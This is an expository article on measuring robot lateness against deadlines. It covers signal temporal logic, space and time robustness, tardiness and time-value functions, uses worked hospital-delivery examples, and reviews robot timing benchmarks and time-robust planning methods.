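# Measuring how late a robot is: time robustness, deadline relaxation and timing weights, and what they say about a delayed obligation

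## Deadlines as formulas, and why a yes-or-no verdict is not enough

Signal temporal logic (STL) is a formal language for conditions on how the state of a system changes over time. Its statements include explicit time limits, so an engineer can write a rule such as "bring the dose within 30 minutes" as a formula, and a program can check a recording of a robot's movements against it. The classical result is a yes-or-no verdict on whether the robot met the rule. A robot that brings a dose seven minutes late gets the same verdict as one that never brings it, though few nurses would consider the two equally bad. Since the late 2000s, researchers have proposed several numbers to report alongside the verdict. Some are in metres or degrees and others in minutes, so anyone judging a late delivery has reason to check which one they are reading.

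Amir Pnueli introduced temporal logic into system design in 1977. Donzé and Maler (2010), in *Robust Satisfaction of Temporal Logic over Real-Valued Signals*, list three features of the framework that developed from it: time is only an order of events, states are discrete, and the answer is yes or no. Two later extensions kept the yes-or-no answer. Metric temporal logic (MTL) added clock time, and Maler and Ničković (2004), in *Monitoring Temporal Properties of Continuous Signals*, then added numerical conditions on quantities such as voltage or position to create signal temporal logic (STL).

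Such formulas are well suited to hospitals. *Clinical Pathways as Safety Specifications for Physical AI in Hospital Wards* (2026) proposes that ward robots use STL to check care against a clinical pathway, which is a standard plan of treatment. Much of a pathway translates directly into STL because it already contains scheduled windows and ordered steps. Under the proposal, clinicians control the rules, and the robot can evaluate a formula but cannot write or change one.

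### Signals, predicates and two operators

A signal is a record of the robot's state at every moment. For a delivery robot, the state might include its position and the contents of its tray. A predicate is a statement about the state at a single moment, such as "the robot is within half a metre of the bed". STL puts every numerical predicate into the form f(x) ≥ 0, where x is the state and f is a function the engineer chooses. For the half-metre predicate, f is 0.5 minus the distance to the bed in metres, which is zero or more exactly when the robot is close enough.

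Two operators extend predicates over time:

- F[a,b] p means that p holds at some moment between a and b.
- G[a,b] p means that p holds at every moment between a and b.

*Temporal logics and formal synthesis for robot planning and control* (Tumova, Verhagen and Vahs, 2026), a tutorial for roboticists, uses these letters, but many papers write F as a diamond and G as a square. Times are counted from when the formula is evaluated, which for a delivery is when the request is made.

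A deadline of 30 minutes is then F[0,30] p, where p means "at the bedside with the dose". A duty to be somewhere for a stretch of time has the form G[a,b] p. If a nurse needs the robot at the bedside from minute 30 to minute 35, the formula is G[30,35] p. The operators can also be nested, so F[0,30] G[0,10] p means that an unbroken ten-minute stay begins within the first 30 minutes. Maler and Ničković use the same pattern in *Monitoring Properties of Analog and Mixed-Signal Circuits* to require that whenever a trigger rises in a circuit, a quantity falls below 1 within 600 time units and then stays below 1 for at least 300. Putting G around the whole formula turns it into a standing rule, so G(request → F[0,30] p) covers every request in a shift.

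The truth of a long formula follows from the truth of its parts. At a given time t:

- f(x) ≥ 0 is true if the value of f at time t is zero or more.
- "Not φ" is true if φ is false.
- "φ and ψ" is true if both parts are true.
- F[a,b] φ is true if φ is true at one or more moments between t + a and t + b.
- G[a,b] φ is true if φ is true at all of those moments.

Formal definitions usually start from another operator, "until". The formula φ U[a,b] ψ means that ψ becomes true at some moment in the window and φ holds up to then. F[a,b] φ is the special case "true U[a,b] φ", and G[a,b] φ is short for "not F[a,b] not φ". Each rule refers only to shorter formulas, so a program can evaluate the predicates first and then the formulas built from them.

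The link between F and G means that F[0,30] p is false, and the deadline missed, exactly when "not at the bedside with the dose" is true at every moment of the first 30 minutes. Nothing that happens after minute 30 affects whether the formula is true.

### Four runs of a hospital robot

Suppose a patient's request arrives at minute 0 and a robot must bring the dose to the bedside within 30 minutes. Here are four ways it could go.

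| Run | When p holds (at the bedside with the dose) | F[0,30] p |
|---|---|---|
| A | minute 25 to minute 35 | true |
| B | minute 37 to minute 42 | false |
| C | minute 37 onward | false |
| D | never | false |

Run A meets the deadline with five minutes to spare. It also meets the stricter F[0,30] G[0,10] p, because its stay lasts ten minutes. Runs B, C and D all get the same "false", although B and C deliver seven minutes late and D never delivers. B leaves after five minutes, while C stays. Donzé and Maler object that a yes-or-no answer to a timing rule cannot distinguish an event that barely misses its time limit from one that misses it by a long way or never occurs.

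Published statistics can also merge late requests with those never completed. *A State Based Dispatch Controller for Hospital Delivery Robots* (2026) simulates hospital transport and gives a single percentage for requests that were "late or incomplete". In one scenario, with people doing all the carrying, that share was 55.11% when specimens had a 25-minute deadline and 38.26% when they had 60 minutes. Adding robots under either of two dispatch rules changed those figures by less than a third of a percentage point (the rules sent the robots on few missions). The choice of deadline therefore affected the result far more than the robots did, and the deadlines were assumptions that the comparison cannot confirm. Readers also cannot tell from the 38.26% figure how many of those requests were a minute late and how many were never completed.

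A yes-or-no verdict is suitable for proving that a machine never exceeds a limit, even slightly, provided the limit is in the right place. In *Some Thoughts on Runtime Verification*, Maler doubts that this is common outside hardware and software. He argues that for systems with physical functions, engineers practically never have a formal division of all behaviours into good and bad, and that airplanes mostly fly without one. His example of a useful monitor is for requests with a time limit. It picks out the customers who have already waited a good while, when there is still time to serve them. In the hospital example, somebody presumably chose 30 minutes because it is a round number, and a verdict that changes between minute 30 and minute 31 is more precise than the medical judgement behind it.

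Almagor et al. (2016) apply the point to success as well. A specification that every request eventually gets a response allows good and bad ways of responding, and they want the output of verification to reflect the difference.

### Space robustness

The best-known numerical alternative to a yes-or-no verdict is space robustness, a signed number for how far a signal's values clear or miss the required thresholds. It goes back to *Robustness of Temporal Logic Specifications for Continuous-Time Signals* (Fainekos and Pappas, 2009), which begins with two signals and the rule that whenever the value drops below −10, it must rise above 10 within 2 time units. Both signals satisfy the rule, but one only just does, and a little noise is enough to make it fail. An engineer would want to know about this difference, but a verdict of "true" for both doesn't show it.

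Their remedy is to keep the number behind each predicate and not only its sign. In their version a predicate picks out a set of acceptable states, and its score is the distance from the current state to the edge of that set, positive inside and negative outside. The half-metre rule already has this form. A robot at the bed scores 0.5, and a robot three metres away scores −2.5. Writing ρ for the score, the rules for longer formulas are:

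- ρ(not φ) = −ρ(φ)
- ρ(φ and ψ) = the smaller of ρ(φ) and ρ(ψ)
- ρ(F[a,b] φ) at time t = the maximum of ρ(φ) over all moments between t + a and t + b
- ρ(G[a,b] φ) at time t = the minimum of ρ(φ) over the same moments

These are the Boolean rules again with numbers in them. If true counts as +1 and false as −1, taking minima and maxima gives back the ordinary verdict, which is how Donzé and Maler set up their definitions. (On continuous signals a maximum may not exist, and careful papers write supremum and infimum. Nothing below depends on this.)

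The score is sound, meaning that a positive score implies that the signal satisfies the formula and a negative score implies that the signal violates it. Under Fainekos and Pappas's definition, a score of zero can go with either verdict, because a state on the edge of a set has distance zero whether or not the edge belongs to the set. If the score is r, any signal that stays closer than |r| to the original at every moment is guaranteed the same verdict.

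In general, |r| can underestimate how far a signal can move before the verdict changes. Fainekos and Pappas give the example of a signal that sits at 0 forever, under the rule that it must always lie either between −1 and 2 or between −2 and 1. The signal could move by almost 2 in either direction without breaking the rule, yet its score is only 1. But they prove that when a signal violates a formula containing only predicates, "or" and F, |r| is the exact distance to the nearest signal that would satisfy it. The deadline F[0,30] p has this form, so when it is missed, space robustness gives the exact spatial distance to meeting it.

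*Privacy-Preserving Robust Monitoring of Dense-Time Temporal Logic* (2026) describes the min/max version as the most commonly used for testing and monitoring. Engineers also apply it to deadlines. In *Trajectory Optimization for UAV-Based Medical Delivery with Temporal Logic Constraints* (2025), a drone has to come within a set distance of each hospital during that hospital's time window, and the score is the maximum over the window.

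### What the score gives for a late robot

To compute this score for the hospital runs, we assume that the half-metre rule defines "at the bedside" and that the dose is in the tray from the start, so only distance varies. Run A reaches the bed, so its best value within 30 minutes is 0.5. In runs B and C, we assume the robot is still in a corridor 40 metres away at minute 30 and has been no closer, so both score 0.5 − 40 = −39.5. In run D, we assume it is one metre from the bed at minute 30 and stays there for good behind a parked trolley, so it scores 0.5 − 1 = −0.5.

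All four signs are correct, so soundness holds. But the ranking makes no sense as a measure of lateness. The robot that never delivers scores just below the threshold, while the two robots that deliver seven minutes late score 39 metres worse.

A better f, perhaps one that uses travel time instead of distance, could change how D ranks against the others, but it could not separate B from C. The score of F[0,30] p is a maximum over the first 30 minutes, so two runs that are identical up to minute 30 get the same score whatever happens afterwards. Treating p as a yes-or-no fact with no distance behind it doesn't help either, because the score is then +1 or −1, which gives the same information as the verdict.

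The problem also affects deadlines that the robot meets. Donzé and Maler draw three signals that must be positive at some moment in a window. One is positive for much of the window, one has a single short spike, and one becomes positive just before the window closes. All three reach the same peak, so they have the same space robustness. A fourth signal, which is the third delayed slightly, violates the rule. In the hospital, a robot that reaches the bed at minute 5 and a robot that reaches it at minute 29 both score 0.5, but a two-minute delay would make only the second robot miss the 30-minute deadline.

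Fainekos and Pappas hold the time stamps fixed when they analyse timed recordings, and they state that they are not studying robustness to timing constraints, so none of this is a mistake on their part. The score is also useful to a planner before the deadline, because an optimiser can improve it gradually by moving the robot closer to the bed, which at a steady speed usually means arriving sooner. But a score of −0.5 does not mean "barely late".

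A robustness score in metres from the bed is the wrong measure of how serious a late dose is. Donzé, Ferrère and Maler (2013), in *Efficient Robust Monitoring for STL*, do write that robustness is useful for assessing the severity of a malfunction in a working system. That is reasonable for a pump that should stay below a certain temperature, since ten degrees over is normally worse than one, but a late dose is a different sort of failure.

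Donzé and Maler offer time robustness instead, a signed number for how far events can shift in time before the verdict may change. Other measures, including the plain count of minutes past the deadline, give different results for the four runs. B and C arrive at the same minute, so a measure of arrival alone cannot separate them, and D has no arrival to measure. *Lexicographic Minimum-Violation Motion Planning using Signal Temporal Logic* (2026) compares several scores for STL formulas, each with distinct properties. One question is which number best describes the delay.

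The other question is whether that number, once chosen, measures how serious the delay is. A seven-minute delay is the same length whether the tray holds a routine vitamin or a seizure drug, and whether the robot stopped for a patient who had fallen in the corridor or for no reason. The delay's moral weight, meaning how serious the failure to perform on time is, may depend on those facts as much as on its length.

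## Lateness, tardiness and the value of finishing late

The plainest number for a late delivery is the count of minutes past the deadline. It comes from scheduling theory, the study of which job a machine should do when. Each job has a deadline d and a completion time C, and the basic measures are arithmetic on those two:

- Lateness is L = C − d, which is negative when the job finishes early.
- Tardiness is max(0, L), so every job that finishes on time scores zero.
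- Weighted tardiness is tardiness multiplied by a weight w, the cost of one minute's delay to that job.
- The unit penalty is 1 if the job is late and 0 if it is not.

For a set of jobs, maximum lateness is the largest L, and the miss rate is the share of jobs that miss their deadlines.

For the hospital robot, d is 30 and the completion time is the first minute the robot is at the bedside with the dose. The weight of 3 below is arbitrary. Weights affect what a robot does only when it has to choose which of several jobs to delay.

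| Run | Completion | Lateness | Tardiness | Weighted tardiness (w = 3) | Unit penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | minute 25 | −5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| B | minute 37 | 7 | 7 | 21 | 1 |
| C | minute 37 | 7 | 7 | 21 | 1 |
| D | never | no value | no value | no value | 1 |

The miss rate for the four runs is 75%. The maximum lateness of the three deliveries is 7 minutes, but with run D included there is no maximum, because the lateness of an undelivered dose grows without limit.

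The ward therefore has to decide how to count D. If it leaves out undelivered doses, mean tardiness is 14/3, or about 4.7 minutes, and a robot could improve its average by abandoning any delivery that is already late. If it counts D's lateness up to the end of an eight-hour shift, D is 450 minutes late and the mean rises to 116 minutes. The unit penalty doesn't require this choice, but it is only the yes-or-no verdict on F[0,30] p expressed as a number.

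Averaging lateness instead of tardiness causes a different problem. The mean lateness of A, B and C is 3 minutes, because A's five early minutes cancel some of the delay in B and C. The patient in run B doesn't benefit from another patient's early dose, which is a good reason to set negative values to zero.

Runs B and C have the same values in every column, but their lateness would differ if the job were defined as the full ten-minute stay in F[0,30] G[0,10] p, which has to end by minute 40. Run A completes the stay at minute 35 and run C at minute 47, so their lateness is still −5 and 7. Run B never completes it, so, like run D, it has no lateness value.

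### Hard, firm and soft deadlines

Engineers sort deadlines by what a late result is still worth. *Improving rewards in overloaded real-time systems* (2018) describes hard real-time systems as those where every job must meet its deadline and a miss could create a safety hazard. Soft real-time systems allow some flexibility, and the scheduler tries to maximise total utility. Some soft models make the work itself flexible by splitting a job into a mandatory part and an optional part, with the reward depending on the latter.

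Firm deadlines lie between hard and soft ones, because a late result is worthless but does no damage. *A Framework for Automated Competitive Analysis of On-line Scheduling of Firm-Deadline Tasks* (2014) gives each task a utility value, which the scheduler receives only for jobs that finish by their deadlines.

*Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents* formally defines a deadline as a constraint on the utility function, rather than as part of the description of the environment. An action has the same utility at any time before the deadline and makes no difference after it. A starter's pistol is the opposite case, where the constraint is on acting too early.

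A 30-minute deadline can therefore be hard, firm or soft depending on what is in the tray, but the formula F[0,30] p is the same in all three cases.

The unit penalty fits firm deadlines well and hard ones less well, although people use it for both. *TempoNet* (2026), a scheduler trained by reinforcement learning, gets a reward for each completed job and a penalty for each missed deadline. The paper justifies the penalty by noting that a miss in a safety-critical system can lead to failure, and calls it a soft constraint that approximates the hard requirement. But because the penalty is finite, enough completed jobs can make up for a miss, which no number of them could do in a truly hard system.

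### Time-value functions

Three categories are too few for most real tasks. Jensen, Locke and Tokuda proposed a more general description in 1985, in *A Time-Driven Scheduling Model for Real-Time Operating Systems*. They gave each process a function that maps its completion time to its value for the system. These are now called time-value or time-utility functions, and the deadline is one feature of the curve.

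Four shapes cover a lot of robot work:

- **Step.** The value is constant until the deadline and zero afterwards. This suits carrying a blood sample to a courier who leaves at a fixed time.
- **Cliff.** The value drops far below zero at the deadline. This suits pressing an emergency stop, where a late press or no press means an injury.
- **Linear decay.** The value falls steadily from the start. This suits a hot meal, which is a little worse every minute.
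- **Plateau.** The value stays level until the deadline and then declines. This suits making up a bed for a patient who arrives at three o'clock, since nobody needs the bed earlier and every later minute keeps the patient waiting.

Here is what they give for the hospital runs, with illustrative numbers and a value of 1 for the best possible delivery.

| Shape | Value by completion time | A | B and C | D |
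|---|---|---|---|---|
| Step | 1 until minute 30, then 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Cliff | 1 until minute 30, then −10 | 1 | −10 | −10 |
| Linear decay | from 1 at minute 0 down to 0 at minute 100 | 0.75 | 0.63 | 0 |
| Plateau | 1 until minute 30, then down to 0 at minute 90 | 1 | 0.88 | 0 |

The step and the cliff rank the runs the same way but differ in how much a scheduler should give up to avoid a miss. Only the last two shapes rank a late delivery above no delivery.

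Tardiness turns out to be one of these functions in disguise. Suppose a job is worth V if it is on time and loses w for every minute after the deadline. Its value is then

v(C) = V − w · max(0, C − d),

and the loss compared with an on-time finish, V − v(C), is exactly w times the tardiness. A scheduler that minimises total weighted tardiness is maximising total value on the assumption that every job has a curve of this kind.

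That assumption has two parts, and both are doubtful for a dose of medicine. It says that the fortieth minute of delay adds as much loss as the first, and that the loss never stops growing, which is why run D had no finite score. The plateau in the table has the same slope until minute 90, with w equal to 1/60, but then it levels off because the dose has no value left, so D gets a finite score. Some curves would also have to fall and later go negative, since a dose that arrives shortly before the next one is due may be worse than a skipped dose. How harm grows with delay is a medical question, so the answer has to come from outside the scheduler.

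A sloping curve can also come from uncertainty about the deadline. *Formalizing Preferences Over Runtime Distributions* (2022) shows this for computer programs with a time limit. A result is worth 1 before the limit and 0 after it, but the user does not know the limit in advance. The expected value of finishing at time t is then the probability that the limit is later than t. If the limit is equally likely to be anywhere between zero and some maximum, the expected value falls in a straight line as t increases.

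The same reasoning applies to the ward if a dose either works fully or not at all, and the last useful moment is equally likely to be any time from minute 30 to minute 90. A dose at minute 37 then has a 53 in 60 chance of being in time, or 0.88, the same value as on the plateau. So a soft deadline can represent either a benefit that fades gradually or a firm deadline whose time nobody knows, and both call for the same schedule if only the expected value matters.

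### Misses in a row

Most robots repeat their jobs, and a single average can hide whether the failures are spread out or clustered. Suppose two robots each make 100 deliveries and miss ten deadlines, always by seven minutes. One misses every tenth delivery, while the other misses ten in a row on one night and none after that. Both have a miss rate of 10%, a mean tardiness of 0.7 minutes and a maximum lateness of seven minutes.

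A requirement of the form "at most m misses in any k consecutive jobs" distinguishes the two robots. With m = 1 and k = 10, the first robot passes, since any ten deliveries in a row contain exactly one miss, and the second fails badly. Engineers call such requirements weakly hard. They make sense for control software because a robot arm that skips one correction can usually recover at the next, but may not recover after skipping ten. For a patient who needs a dose every few hours, ten late doses in a row also differ from ten late doses spread over ten patients. The rule still only counts misses, so a one-minute delay counts the same as an hour's delay.

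Francos, Garces and colleagues (2025), in *Operational Reliability of Deadline-Constrained Task Assignment*, object to average failure rates because the rate can stay finite while failures recur forever. They show that queue length is no better as a guide. When requests can expire, each one leaves the queue whether or not anyone serves it, so the queue stays short even if the fleet keeps failing. They instead count the cumulative number of requests that have failed beyond recovery, and call a system stable only if the expected total stays bounded over unlimited running time. A fleet that indefinitely loses one request in a thousand fails this test. They concede that the test is deliberately strict and cannot settle whether a small failure rate is commercially acceptable.

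### How researchers score robots now

ROS 2 is a widely used software framework for robots, in which many small pieces of code compete for processor time. Hasan, Mostafiz and colleagues (2026), in *ReDAGRT*, built a scheduler for it that gives priority to the code that has to run most often. They set each job's deadline to when its next repetition is due and measure lateness as finish time minus deadline. Their "maximum lateness" sets negative values to zero, so the standard term for it is maximum tardiness.

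Their figures for the two default schedulers show why it helps to have both kinds of measure. One missed 74.8% of its deadlines and the other 55.2%, which sounds like a moderate difference. But the worst delay was about 1.76 seconds for the first and 7 milliseconds for the second, a factor of nearly 250. (The two ran under different workloads, so the numbers do not show which is better.)

Hasan and colleagues report miss rates and response times for the new scheduler, but not maximum lateness. Its best configuration missed 47.6% of deadlines, and the results don't show how late those jobs were. The miss rates are also hard to interpret. The rates for four, eight and ten processing threads match, to four decimal places, the rates for deadlines scaled by 0.8, 1.1 and 1.2. Thread count and deadline scaling apparently changed together, so some of the improvement may have come from looser deadlines.

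Two robot benchmarks from November 2026 focus on timing, and both keep the simulated clock running while the model computes. *RoboClock* (Zhao, Hu and colleagues, 2026) has 60 manipulation tasks of three kinds. In 19, the robot must act within a window, for example by closing a tap while the water level is inside a target band. In 24, it must respond quickly to an event, for example by pressing an emergency stop within three seconds of a fault warning. The other 17 require a minimum rate of work.

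Each system gets four scores: partial progress, physical success, success within all the time limits, and success within those limits when the model's thinking time counts. GPT-6 Astra, a general-purpose model from OpenAI, physically completed 22.8% of attempts and completed 19.0% within the time limits, but only 3.0% when its thinking time counted. A smaller robot-control model trained on demonstrations of the tasks scored highest on the last measure, with 8.3%. Human operators controlling the robot remotely reached 96% under the same limits.

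This scheme scores timing as pass or fail. In a task where the robot must freeze at a red light, a robot that stops too late gets full marks for progress and physical success but fails both timed measures. Comparing physical with timed success shows how many attempts broke a time rule, but not by how much or in which direction, and direction can matter a lot. In a film-developing task, the trained model had learned from demonstrations with a 12-second bath. When the instruction changed to 15 seconds, it still lifted the film about three seconds early and scored zero out of ten. The signed timing error suggests that the model was repeating the timing it had learned, which the score alone would not show.

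Of the 42 tasks with explicit time limits, only eight take even their easiest limit from a documented real-world time. Zhao and colleagues set the others mainly by timing a scripted controller and allowing a multiple of its time, usually four for the easy level. These limits are achievable, but they reflect the robot's speed more than the consequences of delay. Documented limits can also fail to reflect those consequences. In a task to reconnect a patient's ventilator, the easy limit of 20 seconds comes from a ventilator's alarm setting. A robot that takes 21 seconds fails just as one that never reconnects the ventilator does, although according to the benchmark's own sources, blood oxygen falls at 45 to 60 seconds in a patient who had been breathing ordinary air.

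The other benchmark takes its deadlines from the physical process. *Action Windows Are Inherently Temporal* (Zhan, Hong et al., 2026) sets 18 tasks, including switching off a cooktop before milk boils over and entering a code before it expires. The window for acting opens when the process reaches a defined state. The simulator finds when it closes by computing what would happen from that state if the robot did nothing more. Average windows range from 2.2 seconds for sudden events to 21.8 seconds for tasks where the robot's own action opens the window.

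At normal speed, all eight automated configurations scored 0.0%, while human operators scored 85.4%. When the simulation counted only a tenth of the models' computing time, the best configuration scored 36.1%, and when it counted only a hundredth, the best scored 50.8%. The robot's movements took as long as before, so slow decisions explain much, but not all, of the failure.

Sixteen of the 18 tasks score 1 for success within the window and 0 for anything else. The other two contain several events and give a fraction based on how many windows the robot hit (minus wrong presses, in one task), so a near miss still earns nothing. All-or-nothing scoring is easier to defend for the expiring code than for the ventilator, because the deadline is firm and an expired code is useless. It is less convincing for the milk, since switching the cooktop off a second late spills less than leaving it on. Zhan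 and colleagues acknowledge that a zero can mean either that the robot failed at the manipulation or that it was doing useful work and ran out of time, and they had to go back to the recorded runs to tell the two apart.

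## Time robustness: how far events can shift before the verdict changes

Lateness and tardiness both need a completion time, so someone must first define when the job is finished. That is easy for a single delivery, but a rule with several conditions and time windows may have no obvious completion time. Donzé and Maler's time robustness avoids this problem because it is calculated from the formula itself. If a robot misses a simple deadline, its time robustness equals the negative of its tardiness. The score can measure something quite different from minutes early or late when the robot meets the deadline or the rule is more complicated.

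### How the score works

The calculation starts with one predicate p at one moment t. We measure how long p keeps the truth value it has at t, and count that length as positive if p is true at t and negative if p is false at t. Measuring into the future gives forward time robustness, and measuring into the past gives backward time robustness.

Rodionova, Lindemann and colleagues (2021), in *Time-Robust Control for STL Specifications*, restate Donzé and Maler's definition in a form equivalent to this, where χ(t) is +1 if p is true at time t and −1 if it is false:

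- Forward: θ⁺(p, t) = χ(t) · (the largest τ such that p keeps the same truth value from t to t + τ)
- Backward: θ⁻(p, t) = χ(t) · (the largest τ such that p keeps the same truth value from t − τ to t)

Suppose p is true from minute 25 to minute 35. Its forward score is 10 at minute 25 and 2 at minute 33. At minute 20 it is −5, because p stays false for another five minutes.

Longer formulas follow the same minimum and maximum rules as in space robustness, but the values of the atomic propositions are lengths of time instead of distances.

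Forward robustness limits how much earlier events can happen, though its name can suggest the opposite. If the whole run had happened ten minutes sooner, a check at minute 25 would depend on what the robot originally did at minute 35. By the same reasoning, backward robustness limits how much later events can happen.

This is probably why the names differ between papers. Rodionova and colleagues (2021) call the forward version "right" because it counts steps to the right along the time axis, and Le, Noorani and colleagues (2024) do the same in *Time-Robust Path Planning with Piece-Wise Linear Trajectory for Signal Temporal Logic Specifications*. But Rodionova, Lindemann and colleagues (2022) call the same formula "left" in *Temporal Robustness of Temporal Logic Specifications*, because it limits how far events can shift to the left. Anyone comparing numbers from two papers has to check the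 formulas.

Both versions are sound in the same sense as space robustness, and a score of zero can again go with either verdict.

Donzé and Maler also combined the two kinds of robustness into a space-time version, which fixes a spatial margin and measures how long the signal keeps it. With a margin of 0.2 metres, for example, "at the bedside" would mean within 0.3 metres instead of half a metre, and the time scores would be calculated using that shorter distance.

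### The four hospital runs

To score F[0,30] p for the four runs, we treat time as continuous and assume the robot had never been at this bedside before the request. Its score is p's largest score in the first 30 minutes.

In run B the robot arrives at minute 37, so p's forward score is −37 at minute 0, −27 at minute 10 and −7 at minute 30. The largest is −7. For any first arrival at time C after a deadline d, the same calculation gives −(C − d), the negative of the tardiness. Run C gets the same score because only the arrival time affects it.

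Run A is on time, with a forward score of 10 and a backward score of 5. The best moment for the forward score is minute 25, when the robot has just arrived and will stay for ten minutes. The best moment for the backward score is minute 30, when the robot has been there for five minutes.

| Run | Lateness | Forward score | Backward score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | −5 | 10 | 5 |
| B | 7 | −7 | −∞ |
| C | 7 | −7 | −∞ |
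| D | no value | −∞ | −∞ |

Lateness with the sign reversed is the backward score for run A and the forward score for runs B and C, so neither column gives it for all three runs. The 10 in the first row is how long the robot stayed, and would be the same if it had arrived at minute 5 and left at minute 15.

The backward scores for B and C are minus infinity because no further delay could make a late delivery punctual. This result requires a log that begins before the request. If the log starts at the request, at minute 0, p has been false for no time at that moment, so its backward score there is 0. The whole formula then also scores 0, which is uninformative, instead of minus infinity.

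Run D has no finite forward score unless the mission has an end. If we stop counting at the end of an eight-hour shift, D scores −450, the same figure we got for tardiness with this cut-off. On a ward with twelve-hour shifts, the same failure would score −690.

Most robots record their state at intervals, which changes the scores slightly. With one reading per minute, run B scores −6 instead of −7. The predicate is false at minute 30 and at the next six readings, then true at minute 37. The 6 is the largest shift, in whole minutes, that leaves the verdict unchanged, and a shift of 7 minutes changes it.

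### Shifting events together or separately

Time robustness gives the distance over which the verdict is guaranteed not to change, but the verdict may also stay the same just beyond that distance. Rodionova and colleagues examined this gap in their 2022 paper by comparing two scores.

The *asynchronous* score is a slightly modified version of Donzé and Maler's, and combines the predicates' scores by taking minima and maxima. The *synchronous* score evaluates only the whole formula at each moment, as though the request had come then, and measures the unbroken stretch of time over which the verdict stays the same.

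For run A, the synchronous forward score is 35 and the asynchronous one is 10. The synchronous score is 35 because the run would still just satisfy F[0,30] p if all of it had happened 35 minutes earlier, with the robot at the bedside from ten minutes before the request until the moment of the request. If the run had been any earlier, the robot would have left before the patient asked.

Rodionova and colleagues prove a theorem about permitted shifts for each score. Let r be the size of the score, ignoring its sign:

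- For the synchronous score, shifting the whole signal by less than r never changes the verdict, and a shift of r or just over does change it.
- For the asynchronous score, each predicate can shift by its own amount, and the verdict stays the same as long as every shift is less than r and in the same direction. The theorem does not guarantee that any larger shift would change the verdict.

They also prove that the asynchronous score is never larger in size than the synchronous one. In run A the bound is loose (10 against 35) because the maximum selects one moment, minute 25, and measures how long p stays true from there. It doesn't account for p being true at another moment in the window, which would still satisfy the formula after the stay has shifted away from minute 25. Separate shifts can't explain the gap, since the formula has only one predicate.

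When there are two agents, the asynchronous score can be more useful than the synchronous one, even when it is smaller. Suppose a nurse has to be present to take the dose. She is at the bedside from minute 20 to minute 30, and the robot is there from minute 25 to minute 35. If both had come earlier by the same amount, they would still have met, and the synchronous forward score is 30. But if the nurse alone had come six minutes earlier, she would have left before the robot arrived. The asynchronous forward score is 5, the most minutes earlier she could have come and still met the robot.

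The two scores agree whenever a signal violates a formula built only from predicates, "or" and F (with "not" allowed only directly in front of a predicate). F[0,30] p is such a formula, so Run B's −7 is exact. The robot would have met the deadline if everything had happened seven minutes sooner.

This exactness disappears if the job includes a stay. The formula F[0,30] G[0,10] p requires an unbroken ten-minute stay that begins within 30 minutes. Runs B and C both have an asynchronous forward score of −7, even though B's robot leaves after five minutes and no shift could make its stay last ten. The score comes from the window between minutes 30 and 40, where the minimum is at minute 30, seven minutes before the robot arrives, so B's early departure doesn't affect it. The synchronous score is −7 for run C and −∞ for run B, which matches their lateness when we counted the full stay as the job.

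A shift is a simple model of delay, whichever score one uses. *Temporal Robustness of Stochastic Signals* (2022), which extends the idea to signals with random variation, considers only shifts, not changes of speed. A robot with a weak battery might take twice as long over every corridor. Its last stop would then be delayed much more than its first, so no single shift would describe the delay.

Shifting predicates can also be hard to interpret physically. *Efficient STL Control Synthesis under Asynchronous Temporal Robustness Constraints* (2023) raises this objection to the earlier control papers and shifts the agents' trajectories instead. Rodionova and colleagues had discussed when the two approaches match, using an example of three drones, each with an altitude and a velocity. If every predicate concerns only one drone, delaying that drone delays its predicates by the same amount. But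 a predicate such as "the nurse is within a metre of the robot" depends on two paths. If only the nurse is five minutes late, the predicate may become true at a different time, stay true for longer or shorter, or never become true.

### Planning for a time margin

Most work on time robustness since 2021 has been about planning a robot's movements so that the plan still works if the timing is slightly off.

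Time robustness is awkward to optimise because it is neither continuous nor smooth. Methods that improve a plan by following a slope therefore don't apply. Rodionova and colleagues used mixed-integer linear programming, a method for problems with linear constraints in which some variables must be whole numbers. It works as follows for a robot with linear dynamics and a fixed number of time steps:

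1. For each predicate and each step, a variable is 1 if the predicate is true and 0 if it is false.
2. A counter runs from the last step back to the first. It adds one for each true step in a row and returns to zero at a false one. Another counter does the same for false steps, with negative numbers.
3. The forward score at each step is the sum of the two counters, leaving out the current step.
4. Further constraints encode the minima and maxima, and the solver looks for the control inputs that give the whole formula the highest score.

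For example, if a predicate is true, true, false, true, true, true, false and false over eight steps, its forward scores are 1, 0, 0, 2, 1, 0, −1 and 0.

In the first case study, a drone has to stay at or above an altitude of 20 from step 20 to step 30, and at or below 10 from step 60 to step 70. The best plan has a forward score of 23, because the drone stays in each zone for 23 steps longer than necessary. It could start up to 23 steps early and still complete the mission. The score gives no guarantee about starting late, which is the more common problem for a delivery robot.

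The second case study has two agents that recharge on fixed schedules. At least one must visit a target region in the first 20 steps, and at least one must visit it again between steps 20 and 40. The solver took 49.69 seconds to find the best plan, which scored 14, compared with 0.34 seconds for the drone. When the researchers asked for a plan with a score of exactly 5, it took 2.12 seconds. A hospital that knows how much margin it needs could save a lot of computing time by asking only for that much.

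Starts on the same ward can be early or late, and a plan that allows for one may not allow for the other. In *Combined Left and Right Temporal Robustness for Control under STL Specifications*, Rodionova, Lindemann and colleagues (2023) give the example of a robot planning a path around a pedestrian who may turn up sooner or later than expected. They score a predicate by the time to its nearest change of truth value, before or after. They prove that each predicate can shift earlier or later by up to the size of the formula's score without changing the verdict.

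The combined score can be smaller than both the forward and backward scores. In the nurse example, both are 5, but the combined score is 2.5. If the nurse is three minutes early and the robot three minutes late, they miss each other, even though each has shifted by less than 5.

The first experiment shows how much the choice of direction matters. A robot had to be in one zone at some moment between steps 10 and 14, and in another at some moment between steps 19 and 23.

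| The plan maximises | Forward score | Backward score | Combined score | Computing time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forward robustness | 10 | 0 | 0 | 2.95 s |
| Backward robustness | 3 | 6 | 3 | 4.78 s |
| Combined robustness | 6 | 4 | 4 | 12.36 s |

The plan with the best forward score is not guaranteed to tolerate even one step of delay. An engineer who maximised "time robustness" without checking the direction could get a plan that fails whenever the robot is late.

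Later planners have mainly tried to reduce computation. Le and colleagues describe a path as a short list of timed waypoints joined by straight lines. The size of the optimisation problem then depends on the number of waypoints rather than the number of time steps, which helps most with long missions. But the method is conservative. A segment that crosses the edge of a region counts as neither inside nor outside it, and a plan can meet its specification without getting a positive score.

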